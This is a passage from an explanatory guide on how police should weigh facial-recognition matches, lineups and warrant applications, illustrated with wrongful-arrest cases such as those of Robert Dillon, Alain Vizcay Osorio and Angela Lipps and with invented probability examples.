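A missing record can weaken the case against someone without clearing him. Suppose plate readers would catch a culprit's car 40% of the time. If they have no sighting of the candidate's car, the odds that he is the culprit fall only to about 60% of what they were, because the culprit could have taken an unmonitored road or someone else's car. An officer should record that result and keep looking. Likewise, if a man cannot say where he was on an ordinary evening eight months ago, that is not evidence of guilt.

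### Why a lineup after a search is weak evidence

In the usual American photo lineup, a witness sees the suspect and five "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If police suspect the wrong man because of a bad tip, he probably looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness who wrongly picks someone will usually pick a filler, which does not harm the suspect.

A face search removes much of that protection, because the software searches for the face most like the culprit's. An honest witness with a good memory may pick an innocent suspect for the same reason the software did. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon in Florida, police make this worse by choosing fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers look even less like the culprit than the suspect does.

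Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 50% of the time when he is in the lineup, an ordinary innocent suspect 6% of the time, and an innocent lookalike 30% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{0.50}{0.06} \approx 8.3 \quad \text{in an ordinary lineup, but only} \quad \frac{0.50}{0.30} \approx 1.7 \quad \text{after a search.}$$

In the burglary example, a candidate at the stricter threshold had a 44% chance of being the culprit if there was only a 10% chance that the culprit was in the gallery. A detective who treats the witness's pick as an ordinary one will think the chance has risen to 87%. With the correct figure for a lookalike, it is about 57%, so more than four in ten of the people witnesses pick in such cases are innocent.

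A 44% chance of guilt before a lineup is not unusually low. Wixted and Mickes's *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* discusses a 2016 study with the Houston police, which estimated that 65% of lineups contained an innocent suspect. If the chance of guilt starts at the remaining 35%, a pick in an ordinary lineup would raise it to about 82%, and a pick of a lookalike would raise it to only 47%.

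If the witness picks nobody, that is weak evidence too. Half of all culprits and 70% of innocent lookalikes go unpicked in this example, so her answer reduces the odds that the suspect is the culprit by less than a third.

### An experiment with lookalikes

Argueta and colleagues measured the effect with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student held a photograph of a "culprit" and sorted eight pictures into those that showed him and those that didn't. After a minute's break, the student saw six faces one at a time and said whether each was the culprit. Every student did this for six culprits.

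Some lineups contained the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger that face-recognition software found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs. The other five faces stayed the same. The table gives the results. Its filler averages and multipliers are calculated from the published percentages.

| Suspect in the lineup | Students who picked the suspect | Students who picked each filler, on average | A pick multiplies the odds by |
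|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 55% | 3% | |
| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 8% | 6% | 6.7 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 | 9% | 7% | 6.3 |
| Lookalike from 24,000 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 |

Students picked the best match from 500 photographs barely more often than the average filler, but they picked the best match from 24,000 more than twice as often as the average filler. They did so even though the researchers had chosen fillers who resembled the culprit, which should protect an innocent suspect more than the practice the ACLU describes. Better fillers may help, but they did not solve the problem here.

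The 20% is imprecise. It comes from 21 picks in 104 lineups, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 29%, and the multiplier from about 2 to 4. The lineups also used only six lookalikes from the largest gallery, and one or two very convincing faces could have raised the average. The students who saw these lookalikes were not the ones who saw the culprits, and two of the six culprits were different as well.

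Real lineups differ from the experiment in ways that could make the effect stronger. All 24,000 photographs in the gallery were of Black men, which makes it comparable to a much larger mixed gallery, but American police search tens of millions of images. A police reviewer also usually chooses the suspect from the software's list. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this would change their conclusion, since the whole list resembles the culprit more closely as the gallery grows. The reviewer could even strengthen the effect by rejecting weaker candidates and keeping those most likely to fool a witness.

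The main reason to trust some of these picks is the witness's confidence. In the Houston study, highly confident identifications of suspects seemed very reliable, although Wixted and Mickes note that nobody knows for certain who is guilty in a real lineup. In the experiment, students who picked someone were also more confident when the culprit was present, rating their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.2 when the best match from 24,000 had taken his place.

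However, a lookalike gives a witness honest reasons to be confident. Argueta and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that larger galleries make witnesses more certain of their mistakes. Certainty was higher with the gallery of 24,000 than with the gallery of 5,000 (5.4), but not clearly higher than with the gallery of 500 (5.8). These averages also include students who picked a filler, so they do not show how sure students were about the lookalike.

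### The arrest of Robert Dillon

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The following August, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. He spent a night in jail and put up the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later, after his lawyer gave them evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*.

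The list below comes from the ACLU's complaint against the city, the sheriff and two officers, so it is one side's account. Points marked as beliefs are those the complaint states "upon information and belief", which means that Dillon's lawyers believe them but have not confirmed them.

- An officer attached two photographs from his phone to his report. They were of low resolution, and the man's face was partly in shadow and at an angle. The lawyers believe that the officer had photographed a computer screen showing the recording, and that the sheriff's office searched with these photographs. The investigator had the recording itself but did not send it.
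- The man collected food without ordering at the counter. The lawyers believe that he had ordered online or through an app, that his account would have held a payment method, a telephone number or an email address, and that police never asked for it.
- The restaurant's manager told the investigator that the man was a regular customer. The lawyers believe that he never looked for earlier visits in older recordings or sales records.
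- After a sergeant at the sheriff's office reported a "93% match", the investigator telephoned Dillon, who denied everything. He said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The investigator did not compare the scar with the footage, and left the call out of the file.
- Plate readers recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day before the incident, the day itself or the day after. The investigator had requested this search, but did not follow up the result.
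- The manager picked Dillon from six photographs, more than two months after the incident. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl.
- The case file has no entries for the next six months. The investigator then applied for a warrant without mentioning the phone call, the plate readers or the regular customer.

The order record was the most valuable of these, because it might have led to the culprit. The manager's remark should also have ended the investigation of Dillon, since a man who fishes for crabs off Fort Myers six days a week is unlikely to be a regular at a restaurant on the other side of the state. The plate-reader evidence is weaker than the complaint suggests, because Dillon could have travelled in another car. Still, every fact that did not depend on his face suggested that he was not the culprit.

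Accounts differ on how many witnesses picked him. Action News Jax's *AI, Wrong Guy* cites a police report in which two witnesses identified him, while the complaint describes only the manager's pick and says nobody showed the girl any photographs. A second pick would have added less than it seems. With the invented figures, two independent picks in ordinary lineups would multiply the odds by about 69, compared with less than 3 for two picks of a lookalike, and even less if the same likeness tends to fool everyone.

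Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports that police denied that the match was the only reason for the arrest and pointed to the lineup. Jacksonville Beach police also said that issuing a warrant was solely the state attorney's decision. Sheriff T.K. Waters told Action News Jax that he would throw out an officer who brought him a match as grounds for an arrest.

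Jacksonville Beach's written policy already called face-recognition results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination". The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably have thought a lineup was such a determination, because the policy set no standard for independent evidence. That reading is plausible, so a force needs to name the evidence that does not count as independent.

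The complaint lists 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, and says that in more than half of them a witness picked the lookalike from a lineup. One of the people arrested was Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. The Jacksonville sheriff's office had him extradited to Florida, and he spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Known cases may not be typical, since lawyers and reporters are more likely to learn of an arrest that went badly wrong.

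### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Michigan State Police had searched about 49 million photographs for a match to an image from the shop's camera. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose Williams, who was ninth on the list, according to Argueta and colleagues. His photograph was an out-of-date driving-licence picture.

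Detectives then ran a lineup, but the woman who picked Williams had not witnessed the theft. According to Garvie, they had shown her the video before she looked at the photographs. She had no memory of the thief, so she could only give an opinion on the same images that the examiner had compared. Her pick was no stronger as evidence than a second reviewer's judgment that the images showed the same person, and having five fillers to compare him with made it easier for her to pick Williams. A checklist for lawyers from Courthouse Libraries BC, in Canada, includes questions about whether a non-witness identified the suspect and whether an eyewitness's pick was the only corroboration.

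Under Detroit's policy at the time, officers already had to treat a match as only a lead and investigate further. After Woodruff's arrest, the city's third known wrongful arrest, the police chief conceded that going straight from a match to a lineup could "taint the photo lineup by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect", according to the ACLU.

Williams sued, and in 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Its police may not arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a match followed by a lineup. Before they show a witness the matched person's photograph in a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The settlement also required training on the technology's risks and an audit of earlier cases in which a match had led to an arrest warrant.

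The rule protects people connected to a crime only by resemblance, because police will usually find no independent evidence against them and so will not hold the lineup. It does not make the lineup more reliable. In the invented example, even if other evidence has raised the odds that a suspect is guilty to 10 to 1, a witness picking the suspect multiplies those odds by only 1.7. Detectives should therefore decide whether the other evidence would justify an arrest without the pick.

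That year Williams also opposed AB 1814, a California bill that would have barred police from relying on a match as the sole basis for an arrest or a search. He said it would not have protected him, because Detroit police had a lineup identification as well as a match. The bill's supporters replied that California had no such limit, and that a minimum rule was better than none. The bill did not become law.

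Both sides had a point. The bill could have helped someone like Randal Quran Reid, whom police arrested on a Louisiana warrant that, according to the ACLU, rested solely on a false match. But it would still have allowed what police did to Williams, Woodruff and, by the ACLU's account, Dillon. A rule against using a match alone can even encourage officers to run a quick lineup to get the second piece of evidence they need.

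Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), police who have used facial recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence that he committed the crime. The law took effect in July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). The phrase "other evidence" leaves room for an officer to argue that his own comparison of the photographs qualifies.

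Florida legislators considered stricter wording in 2026, but the bill failed. The Florida Senate's *SB 1202* (2026) would have required a basis for suspicion "independent of the use of facial recognition technology" before any lineup. It would also have required a recent photograph showing how the suspect looked at the time of the crime, and fillers who resembled the witness's description of the culprit. The bill would have let police show a suspect to the same witness only once. Police learn little from a second lineup, because the witness may recognise the suspect from the first.

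## Seeking a warrant, making an arrest and disclosing the search

Once police have evidence against a candidate that does not depend on his face, they may have enough to arrest him. In the United States they need probable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe he committed the crime. This is more than a hunch and much less than the proof a jury needs to convict, but no percentage defines it. Crespo notes in *Probable Cause Pluralism* that the Supreme Court says it is "not possible" to define the term and tells judges to apply "common sense" to "the totality of the circumstances".

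An officer who wants an arrest warrant describes the evidence in a sworn statement, and a judge decides whether it amounts to probable cause. Neither the suspect nor a defense lawyer is there to point out what is missing, so the judge depends on what the officer chooses to write.

In the invented burglary search, 83% of candidates at the stricter threshold were the culprit. A prosecutor could argue that some matches are therefore enough by themselves to justify an arrest, since police surely make some arrests on weaker evidence. But the 83% depended on how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery, which an officer rarely knows. A judge who reads only that the software found a match cannot tell what threshold it used.

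### The ruling in Osorio v. Kilmer

On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled on the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio, which allegedly rested on a face-recognition match alone. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a report by the Argentine legal news outlet Diario Judicial, gives the facts as Vizcay Osorio alleges them.

On 30 August 2024 a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused because she thought his Texas driving licence was fake. A security camera recorded his face clearly, and Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through face-recognition software, which linked it to a booking photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer decided that the profile was Osorio's, but nobody has explained why. In the images filed with the court, both men are Black and have facial hair,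 but they differ in head shape, haircut, features and skin tone.

Kilmer then swore a criminal complaint. He wrote that he had found the booking photograph with investigative tools, compared it with the video and concluded that the two men matched. He did not tell the court that the tool was face recognition. On 9 January 2025, police arrested Osorio in Florida, though he lived in Nebraska. He was in custody until 24 January, by which time Florida had extradited him to Kentucky. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case for good in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

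Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked for judgment on the pleadings, a decision based on the written claims before the two sides exchange evidence. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

Meredith refused. He held that the Constitution forbids arresting someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech. A detective has to assess probable cause himself rather than leave it to the software.

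Kilmer also had a warrant, which normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest. It does not protect an officer who obtained it by knowingly or recklessly making a false or misleading statement, if the rest of his evidence would not have established probable cause. Kilmer's complaint described the crime, but only the supposed match connected Osorio with it. Meredith found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he arrived at Osorio's name.

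Kilmer relied on an earlier case, Snyder v. United States, in which an officer's failure to check information did not make an arrest unlawful. Meredith replied that the information in Snyder came from an FBI file, and that nobody in that case had accused the officer of misleading the judge.

Kilmer's other defence was qualified immunity, a judge-made rule that protects officials from paying damages personally unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Kilmer argued that no court had yet ruled it unconstitutional to base probable cause on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that earlier cases barred officers from relying on unreliable evidence and from obtaining warrants with recklessly false statements. He added that some conduct is so obviously unlawful that no earlier case is needed. His example was a detective who walks down a street asking a Magic 8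 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, whether each passer-by robbed a bank, and then tells a judge that he used investigative tools.

Meredith was using the comparison to criticise unquestioning trust. A detective who never asks how often his software is wrong has no better grounds for trusting it than the man has for trusting the toy. Meredith conceded that the software is probably more reliable than the toy, and in the British laboratory's test it nearly always ranked the right person first when he was in the gallery.

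None of the facts has been proved. Meredith said evidence might show there was more to the investigation, in which case Kilmer could still obtain immunity. Other courts may disagree, since one trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

An officer can also win in court after arresting the wrong person. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that in August 2025 another federal judge, Judith Levy, dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against the Detroit officer who had prepared the warrant for her arrest. Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons". But the victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup after the search, and Levy found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The lawyer said he would appeal.

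The main difference between the cases is probably the lineup. The previous section's experiment suggests that a witness's identification of a lookalike is much weaker evidence than it seems, but it can still protect an officer from liability. An officer who wants to avoid arresting innocent people has to meet a higher standard than avoiding liability requires.

### What to tell the judge

Other officers have used wording as vague as Kilmer's. A Louisiana detective seeking Randal Quran Reid's arrest over the theft of two purses wrote that a "credible source" had identified him. Fortune (2023) reports that, according to Reid's lawsuit, the detective did not mention face recognition. A judge who reads "credible source" will probably think of a person who knows the suspect. Criminal Legal News warns defence lawyers about a similar phrase, "subsequent investigation", which can conceal that software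 supplied the identification.

An honest application should state:

- that police used face-recognition software, which product it was and who ran the search;
- which image they searched, how clear it is, whether anyone edited it, and why they think it shows the culprit;
- whose photographs were in the gallery;
- the person's rank and score, the threshold, and that the score is not a probability;
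- how many other candidates the software returned, and why police set them aside;
- who reviewed the faces, what they knew beforehand and whether they disagreed;
- what evidence does not depend on resemblance;
- what points away from the person, including his own denial.

Suppose the detective in the doorbell burglary has found more evidence against C, the candidate on whom Reid and Osei disagreed. A bad application might read:

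> I used investigative tools to identify the burglar as C. I compared his photograph with the doorbell video and confirmed that they show the same man. C has previously been arrested and lives in the area.

The judge cannot tell from this that software chose C, or that it searched only people who had been in custody. A better application would read:

> An operator used face-recognition software to compare the doorbell image with custody photographs. The image is sharp, but a cap hides the man's hairline and only his left ear is visible. The software reports anyone who scores above 0.80. It returned six people, and C ranked fifth with 0.82. The score is not the chance that C is the burglar, who may not be in the photographs we searched. Two reviewers compared the faces without seeing the scores. One judged that C was the man in the image, and the other could not tell. Both rejected the four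 people who scored higher than C. Two days after the burglary, someone sold a pawnbroker a watch with the same serial number as the stolen one. The pawnbroker took the seller's thumbprint, and a fingerprint examiner who knew nothing about the face search identified it as C's. C says he bought the watch from a stranger. His employer's records show that he left work 35 minutes before the burglary. His workplace is 12 miles from the house, so he had time to get there. We did not find his fingerprints at the house.

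A detective can test a draft warrant application by crossing out everything that depends on what the suspect looks like. All that remains in the bad version is that C has been arrested before and lives nearby, while the better one still has the thumbprint connecting him with the stolen watch. A judge might want more evidence that C was the burglar and not just the seller, but she can decide knowing the weaknesses of the case.

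Virginia's 2022 law instead bars police from including a match in a sworn statement to establish probable cause. This prevents a judge from giving the match too much weight, but it can leave her unaware that a search produced the suspect's name. If a witness then picked him from a lineup, the judge might not realise how little the pick added. Telling her about the search and requiring enough other evidence to establish probable cause would be safer.

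Police who hide a search can also lose a case against someone who may be guilty. After a killing on a Cleveland street in February 2024, officers watching street cameras thought that Qeyeon Tolbert, a man who had walked to a nearby shop, looked like the killer. A detective cited his "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics", according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. The ACLU of Ohio says police sent the shop's video to a state intelligence group, which searched it with Clearview's software.

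Even if the software correctly named the man in the shop, the case depended on the officers' judgment that he was the man who had fired the gun. Police did not disclose in their search warrant application that they had relied on face recognition, and the trial court excluded the evidence. The state appealed. In a brief supporting Tolbert, the ACLU and NACDL argued that the detective had intentionally or recklessly made false statements to the judge. If he had described the face-recognition search and the officers' reasons for suspecting the man in the shop, the judge might have asked for more evidence before police entered anyone's home.

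### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In July 2025 federal marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away, wanted her for a series of bank thefts. Wendela reports in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* that Lipps spent nearly four months in a Tennessee jail awaiting extradition and about two more in North Dakota. Her lawyer then produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dropped all eight charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then, she says, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

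The thief had used fake identification. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a Clearview search, which returned a social media photograph of Lipps. According to Wendela, that photograph was connected to one of the fake IDs, not to a confirmed image of the thief. A thief can put someone else's photograph on a fake ID, so if police searched with the ID portrait, the software could have worked perfectly and still led them to an innocent person.

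Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, received the result and asked for an arrest warrant. Lipps alleges that he did nothing to corroborate the result. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she says that she had never been to North Dakota and did not look like the woman in the surveillance video, that no bank witness had identified her, and that no transaction or other record placed her in the state.

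She sued Heck and the city in September 2026 for $10 million, alleging false arrest, malicious prosecution and violations of her constitutional rights. She also accuses the city of failing to train and supervise its officers. The city denies wrongdoing and says nobody relied on the match alone. The court has not yet decided whether Heck had other evidence. If he did, he should be able to say what it was and when he obtained it.

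Police could have sought the bank records before the arrest, and they had a strong reason to, because Lipps lived so far from the crime. When software searches the whole country, an innocent lookalike it finds will usually live far from the crime, while most culprits live closer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of innocent lookalikes live more than 300 miles from the crime but only 5% of culprits do. Living that far away then divides the odds that a candidate is the culprit by 16, so the 83% probability from the burglary example falls to about 23%. Bank fraudsters may travel more than burglars, and if 20% of them live that far away, the probability is about 55%. Osorio, Lipps and Robert Dillon all lived hundreds of miles from the crimes police accused them of.

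A suspect in another state may also spend longer in jail, because that state has to hold him until the state seeking him collects him. Before asking another state to make an arrest, an officer should find out where the person was on the day of the crime. If there is no risk that he will flee, destroy evidence or hurt someone, the officer can contact him first and ask.

An officer who calls a suspect should give him a case number, a way to confirm that the call is genuine and an address for sending evidence. When the investigator in Dillon's case rang him, Dillon offered to cooperate. He then called his local police in Fort Myers, where an employee thought the investigator's call sounded like a hoax. Someone at the Jacksonville police knew of no investigation and thought it was a scam, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026).

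### When another agency supplies the name

A match can pass through several organisations before anyone makes an arrest. In Dillon's case, the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search for the police in Jacksonville Beach, using a system maintained by the Pinellas County sheriff's office. At the system's peak in 2021, more than 260 agencies could search it, according to Wired reporting cited in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

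The person who ran the search may not be a police officer. In 2021, banks in Maryland sent a picture of a woman who had impersonated their customers to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. A detective obtained a warrant, stating that he had confirmed the identification by comparing the suspect with an old photograph of Williams. She spent six months in jail, according to the ACLU's account in Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026).

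An officer who receives a name should ask the sender:

- Who ran the search, with what software, and what training did they have?
- Which image did they use, and how do they know that it shows the culprit?
- Whose photographs did they search, and where did this person rank?
- Who else was on the list?
- Did anyone review the faces without knowing the software's answer?
- Has anyone found evidence for or against this person that does not depend on his face?
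- Will they send the original image and the full results, and keep their own copies?

If the sender cannot answer, the officer should treat the name as he would an anonymous tip. He can run a new search with the original image and have it reviewed properly, or look for the culprit another way. He should not describe the sender to a judge as a source who identified the suspect.

Kimberlee Williams wants Maryland police to stop relying on searches by outside organisations altogether. A ban would have protected her, and it makes sense for results from unknown members of a mailing list. It makes less sense when a small force asks a trained examiner in the next county to run a search and receives the full record, because a lack of information about the search is more dangerous than having someone else run it.

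Relying on another agency's searches is a weaker excuse if a force does it routinely. Fargo police had no written policy on face recognition, yet West Fargo police say they received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use their software. A force that regularly asks its neighbour for searches needs its own rules for what to do with the results.

The law on relying on another agency's face-recognition results is unsettled. Under Snyder, an officer can sometimes rely on another agency's information without checking it, and Heck could argue that he relied on fellow officers. Lipps could reply that those officers had only passed on what the software returned, which would make her case more like Osorio's. An officer can avoid the question by finding out what the other agency knows.

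### State limits on arrests

Several states prohibit police from relying on a match alone. Washington's 2020 law bars police from using a result as the sole basis for probable cause, but they may combine it with other lawfully obtained evidence. Maryland's 2024 law has a similar rule but also requires the additional evidence to be obtained independently.

The word "sole" leaves the same gap as "other evidence" in Indiana's lineup law, because an officer can cite his own comparison of the photographs. Maryland's wording makes that argument harder, but doesn't specify what police must do. David Rocah of the ACLU of Maryland blames Kimberlee Williams's arrest on the state's unwillingness to say what further investigation a match requires. He says his organisation asked for more guidance when legislators passed the law and again when the state police wrote model policies. Her arrest came three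 years before the law, so it isn't evidence of whether the law works.

A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reported in November 2026. To close the gap left by the word "sole", such a bill would need to state that neither an officer's comparison of the photographs nor a lineup held after the search counts as independent evidence.

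A police force's own policy can also matter in court. Florence's policy already said that face recognition could not establish probable cause without further investigation, and Meredith treated this as a warning Kilmer had received. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a proven violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges, but a judge might still treat the policy as evidence of what an officer knew.

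### What the defence should receive

In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in State v. Miles that prosecutors must disclose any use of face recognition in an investigation, along with information about how police used it. The court called such disclosure "necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial" (Lesley, 2026, *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*). Lesley writes for EPIC, a privacy group that had joined NACDL and others in urging the court to rule this way.

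Lesley describes the ruling as requiring "some discovery", so lawyers may still argue about how much detail prosecutors owe. A defence lawyer can do little with a bare statement that police used the technology. To check the search, she needs the original recording, the image police searched, any edits, the gallery, the threshold and the software version. She also needs the full candidate list with scores, and the reviewers' notes. If C went to trial, his lawyer would want to know that four people had scored higher than him, and that one of the two reviewers could not tell whether he was the man in the image.

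Washington's law requires agencies to tell defendants about the use of face recognition in good time before trial, and Maryland's also requires disclosure. But a defendant may plead guilty long before a trial, so prosecutors should disclose the search before they offer a plea deal. The defendant can then decide whether to contest the identification.

Police can disclose only the records they have kept. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy requires forces to update records of face searches as they work and to keep them in accordance with the rules on exculpatory evidence, meaning evidence that helps the accused. Those records should include searches that returned nobody and candidates whom reviewers rejected. The policy also requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group but leaves each force to fill in the percentage. A figure taken from tests on clear photographs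 is not a meaningful standard for camera stills.

### England, Wales and the EU

Police in England and Wales can usually arrest a suspect without a warrant. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect the person committed an offence and to believe that an arrest is necessary. An arrest may be necessary, for instance, to allow a prompt and effective investigation or to stop the suspect from disappearing.

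Reasonable suspicion is a low standard, and a good match with some supporting evidence may meet it. The second requirement gives an officer a separate reason to hesitate before making an arrest. If the suspect has a known address and a job, and is willing to talk, the officer can invite him to a voluntary interview. Thames Valley Police maintain that their arrest of Alvi Choudhury was lawful, but they might have avoided it by first asking him where he was on the day of the burglary.

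If a case goes to court, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose material that could reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. A higher-ranked candidate or a reviewer's "cannot tell" could easily qualify, so police should tell prosecutors about both.

In the EU, national law decides when police may arrest someone. Under a 2016 directive on police data, a decision that seriously affects a person may rest solely on automated processing only if the law authorises it and provides safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene. The AI Act's ban on adverse decisions based solely on a face search will also apply from December 2027. A 2012 directive gives people in detention, or their lawyers, access to the documents they need to challenge an arrest effectively. When an arrest began with a face search, those documents should include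 the record of the search.

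## Responding to a live alert in the street, shop or casino

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, a gallery of people the user wants to find. When the software reports a match, an officer has a few minutes to decide what to do, with the person in front of him, whereas a detective who searches a recording after a crime has days or months to check a match before arresting anyone.

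The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) of a case against London's Metropolitan Police describes the force's system. If a passer-by matches nobody on the watchlist, the software immediately deletes the data it took from their face. A trained operator monitors the cameras, and the system blurs the faces of people it has not matched. Forces usually compile a watchlist for each deployment and discard it afterwards, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*.

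The Metropolitan Police's watchlists in 2026 had between about 15,000 and 19,000 entries, far fewer than the 19 million photographs in the national database, so a passer-by is less likely to be mistaken for someone on the list. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for British police, told LBC that he wants a national watchlist of serious offenders but would use it selectively. If a London team played a Manchester team, he would look for people wanted in Manchester, but not for those wanted in Devon and Cornwall. Searching for fewer people would also limit false alerts.

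A great advantage of a live alert is that the person can answer it at once. By contrast, Angela Lipps spent months in jail before her lawyer produced the records that cleared her. But an officer who has just heard that a wanted man is approaching may read the person's nervousness or irritation as a sign of guilt.

### Handling the stop

An officer responding to an alert should:

1. Compare the live image with the watchlist photograph before approaching, looking for differences as well as likenesses, and let the person pass if the faces clearly differ.
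2. Decide how long the check may take.
3. Explain that a camera has flagged the person, and ask for his name and date of birth without mentioning the name on the watchlist.
4. Ask for documents, and compare the photographs on them with the person.
5. Look for differences that the camera may have missed, such as height, scars or tattoos.
6. Check that the reason for putting the person on the watchlist still applies.
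7. Let him go when the time is up if there is still real doubt about who he is.
8. Record a false alert, including what ruled the person out and how long the stop lasted.

British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, already compare the images before deciding whether to approach someone, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. This can spare an innocent person from being stopped. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that the software wrongly flagged ten people in London in the year to September 2025. Police did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six.

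An officer should ask for the person's name without suggesting one. If the officer asks "Are you Daniel Cole?", a wanted man learns which name to deny, and an innocent man's denial sounds like a lie. An open question lets the officer compare the answer with the person's documents and the watchlist.

The most contentious step is letting someone go while doubt remains, since he may be dangerous. If the watchlist entry is for murder, an officer has good reason to check more thoroughly than for shoplifting. But the officer still needs a legal basis to hold the person, and the seriousness of the crime doesn't make the alert stronger evidence. If the officer has to release him, he can record the time and place of the sighting, and detectives can keep looking for evidence.

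Recording a false alert matters because the same resemblance can trigger another. The force may need to replace the watchlist photograph or warn operators about the person it keeps matching. The force also has to keep the record after the images are deleted. British Transport Police delete alert images within 24 hours, which protects privacy but could leave an innocent person with little evidence for a complaint. Officers should tell the person about the deadline and ask whether they want the images kept.

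### The arrest of Jason Killinger

In September 2023 Jason Killinger, a long-haul truck driver, was leaving the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, when security guards stopped him. The casino's software had matched his face with that of a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the property. The guards called the police, who sent a rookie officer, Richard Jager.

Killinger had several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence that met Real ID, the federal standard for identity cards. It showed his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. He says he also tried to show Jager a UPS pay stub and his vehicle registration, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*.

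Jager phoned his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, because the documents conflicted with the match. According to Biometric Update, DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so they could check his fingerprints. Jager replied that he suspected Killinger of conspiring with one or more people at the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state agency that issues driving licences. He arrested Killinger for trespassing, and Killinger says he spent several hours in handcuffs and needed treatment for his shoulder.

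The licence should have made Jager doubt the match. Instead, he explained it away by inventing a second crime, for which he had no evidence, in which the banned man had recruited a corrupt official and obtained papers in a false name. Under that theory, no licence could help Killinger, since a more convincing one would only suggest a better-connected accomplice. The theory was also very unlikely, because the man would have done all this to get back into a casino that had banned him for sleeping.

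An officer can guard against this by deciding, before he looks at any documents, what would persuade him that the alert is wrong. If he cannot think of anything, he is not really checking. If he suspects a forgery, he should look for a fault in the document or a conflict with official records.

DeSantis's instruction also reversed the proper order, because American police need probable cause before they make an arrest and cannot arrest someone to find out whether they have it. Fingerprints would have been excellent evidence of Killinger's identity, but the prospect of getting them did not justify taking him into custody.

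There was also no urgency, because a ban is meant to keep someone off the premises and Killinger was already leaving. Even if the match had been right, Jager could have let him go and asked the casino for the banned man's photograph and records.

Killinger sued, and his amended complaint says that Jager took full responsibility in sworn testimony on 22 January 2026. Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened, because a match required corroboration and there was none. He has since attended training on facial recognition and says he would decide differently now. According to a news story collected by the AI Incident Database, a Reno detective also testified that she had concluded that Jager wrongly jailed Killinger, and that she had been ordered not to write a report.

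The casino settled with Killinger for an undisclosed amount. In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du allowed him to add the city as a defendant for training its officers poorly. Our Town Reno reports that qualified immunity protects Jager from the claim over the arrest itself but does not protect the city. Jager still faces other claims, including excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence.

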